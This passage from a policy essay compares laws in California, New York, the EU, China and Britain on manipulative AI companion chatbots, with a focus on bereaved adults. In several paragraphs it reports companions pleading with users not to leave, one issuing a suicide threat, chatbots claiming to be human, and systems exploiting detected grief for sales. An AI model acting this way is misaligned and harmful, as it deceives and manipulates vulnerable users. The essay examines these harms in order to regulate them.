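California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, combines a few rules for everyone with stricter ones for minors. Companies must tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind her at least every three hours that she isn't talking to a human and should take a break. Users can sue, so they needn't wait for a regulator to act, as Mills notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (2026). The legislature removed a provision in an earlier version of the bill that would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other tactics for keeping people engaged.

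New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires the three-hourly reminder for adults as well, and it too requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. In both states, a bereaved woman who wrote that she wanted to die would receive help. But if she wrote that she missed her husband, and the companion begged her not to leave it too, neither law would clearly forbid that reply.

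The bills in Congress mostly concern children. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a package of measures in June. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced its own proposals, which also cover chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless". News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes another bill, which would stop chatbots from having romantic interactions with children. The two chambers had not agreed by October, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

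None of these bills would do much for a bereaved adult. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a wider AI bill that would override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, that bill could remove the protection that adults now have in California and New York.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025 that use all three approaches. Services that offer emotional companionship would have to let any user leave easily and end the conversation promptly when asked, which would prohibit the pleas that De Freitas and his colleagues found. Companies would also have to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and step in if they found extreme distress or addiction. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use an emotional companion, and companies could not offer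 older users a simulation of a relative. That last rule would prevent an elderly widow from talking to an imitation of her husband even if she was coping better than a 45-year-old widow who was allowed to.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closest to treating vulnerability as a condition anyone can be in. In its 2021 guidance, it tells firms that any customer may become vulnerable. It defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly if a firm doesn't take enough care. It groups the causes under health, resilience, capability and life events such as bereavement. In October 2020, during the pandemic, the regulator found that 53% of British adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability.

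The definition is so wide that vulnerable people would make up most of those harmed even if they were at no greater risk than anyone else. The figure is therefore useless for picking out a small group, but it is a good reason for banks to design ordinary services for people who are having a hard time. The guidance applies to financial firms, so it protects a bereaved woman when she calls her bank but not when she uses a companion app.

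| Rule | Status | Whom it protects | Does it help a newly bereaved adult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | Everyone | Yes, if manipulation impairs her decision and significant harm is likely |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | In force | People vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation | Not on account of grief |
| EU consumer law | In force | The average consumer, with a special test for listed groups | Partly, mainly if a trader knowingly exploits her loss |
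| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed November 2026 | Everyone, with a wider test of vulnerability | Probably |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed September 2026 | Minors | Only indirectly |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Everyone, with more for minors | If she is suicidal or might take the chatbot for a person |
| New York's companion law | In force | Everyone | She gets reminders, and help if she is suicidal |
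| US federal bills on children | Not passed | Minors | No |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft published December 2025 | Everyone, with more for minors and older people | Yes |
| British financial guidance | In force | Any customer whose circumstances make harm more likely | Yes, but only with financial firms |

Laws written specifically for AI companions give adults the least protection against manipulative tactics. California and New York regulate whether a user knows she is talking to a machine and what happens if she is suicidal, but these rules don't cover most of the manipulation in the earlier experiments.

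### Disclosures, reminders and age checks

Telling users that a companion is an AI prevents one kind of deception, and it is needed because some chatbots claim to be human. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips describes asking several chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. A character on Character.ai replied, "Yes, I am." Another, playing Oscar Wilde, claimed to be "quite human", though anyone who chooses to chat with Oscar Wilde presumably knows it isn't really him.

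Disclosure does much less against the other tactics. Jessie's promise of one more thing worked on people who knew she was an AI, and the suicide threat frightened a woman who knew it came from a machine. A label also might not help people who think the chatbot is an AI with a divine message for them, because they already believe it is an AI.

There is little direct evidence on break reminders in companion apps, but online gambling offers a parallel. In 2014 Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths studied a site that had begun showing players a message after 1,000 slot-machine games in a row. About nine times as many players stopped at that point as before, but they were still only about 1% of those who reached it. People who have just played 1,000 games are unusually hard to interrupt, so a message might work better on others. But a reminder every three hours never reaches someone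 who opens an app for twenty minutes whenever she feels low.

Even a perfect age check would not protect adults, and existing checks are far from perfect. Mills reports that Italy fined Replika €5 million, partly over its age verification. When Britain began requiring age checks for online pornography in July 2025, apps that disguise a user's location rose to the top of the download charts. Many who downloaded them were probably adults who didn't want to hand over identity documents, so the surge doesn't show how many children got round the checks.

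Writing for a technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification and blanket bans have not worked for social media and should not be extended to chatbots. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. This advice is sensible for children with attentive parents, but children whose parents aren't paying attention may be the most likely to rely on a companion chatbot and the least likely to have anyone adjust its settings.

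A ban on particular tactics would be easier to check than any of these. A regulator could repeat De Freitas's audit of how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. The audit found no manipulative responses from Flourish, which suggests that companies can comply. Inspectors would have to pose as both distressed and contented users, because models can learn to manipulate only the people who are susceptible to it.

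### Would a general ban treat adults like children?

People who object to paternalism say that adults should be free to choose their own company, even company that others think is bad for them. That is a good reason to let a grieving man use a companion, but a poor reason to let the companion lie to him or block him from leaving. A rule against those tactics helps him leave once he has decided to, and he can still ask to be talked into staying.

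Protecting only vulnerable users can be more paternalistic than protecting everyone, because somebody has to decide who is vulnerable. A grieving woman may reasonably resent an app that withdraws features because it classifies her as unable to cope. If the label stays on her account after her grief fades, she goes without those features for no reason. A rule that applies to everyone doesn't require the app to classify her.

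The loss of benefits is a more serious worry, and how much users would lose depends on what the law forbids. Some people credit their companion with easing suicidal thoughts, and one that could not sound warm would be little use to them. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create 'emotional intimacy'* reports a proposal, called "Orwellian" by critics, that targets intimacy. Many users come for intimacy, so they would lose far more from such a ban than from a ban on pleading.

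The EU KIDS Act would by default stop AI companions from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations, because a companion that remembers is easier to depend on. Roeingh points out that a companion that forgot a child had talked of suicide the previous evening could miss the danger the next day. The proposal therefore makes an exception for safety, but using it requires the system to keep the most sensitive things the child has said, which are also the most useful to anyone who wants to manipulate her.

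### A system that can detect grief can exploit it

The same problem affects any policy that relies on detecting a user's state. A program that can detect grief well enough to stop selling can also detect the best moment to sell. The European Commission gives a similar example in its guidelines, where an advertising system secretly infers people's emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Uğuz (2026), in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, argues that grieving and isolated people are ideal customers for companion apps because they are more likely to form intense attachments and confide in them. If so, a company would have to use its detector to reduce its income from some of its most valuable users.

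Detection also produces false alarms. Suppose 5% of a million users are vulnerable, and a detector correctly flags 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It would flag 45,000 vulnerable users and 47,500 who are not vulnerable. These mistakes do almost no harm if the app responds to a flag only by no longer pleading with the user, but if it contacts a relative, 47,500 people would have good reason to complain.

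The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a data policy think tank, warns that rules based on broad ideas of vulnerability may conflict with the privacy law principle that companies should collect as little personal data as they can. The Commission seems to have taken this concern seriously. The Digital Fairness Act would ban harmful personalised pricing when a trader knows with reasonable certainty that a customer is vulnerable, but it would not oblige traders to collect more data to find out. A company could therefore avoid the ban by not checking whether its customers are vulnerable. The Commission's assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerability, which would have been harder to avoid. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this ban doesn't appear in the proposed rules on advertising.

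It is difficult to keep a chatbot from processing signs that a user is vulnerable. A shop can sell a coat without knowing that the customer's father has just died, but if she tells a companion chatbot, it has to process that message to answer her. A model can learn to respond to such messages without a separate detector or a record marked "bereaved", so a ban on detection would leave much of the ability to exploit grief in place. The law can more usefully limit what a company does with the information. It could allow a company to use a sign of distress to switch off sales offers and show a helpline, but forbid using it for advertising, pricing or keeping the user online. Inspectors could test this by having two invented users send the same messages, except that one mentions a funeral, and comparing the sales offers they receive.
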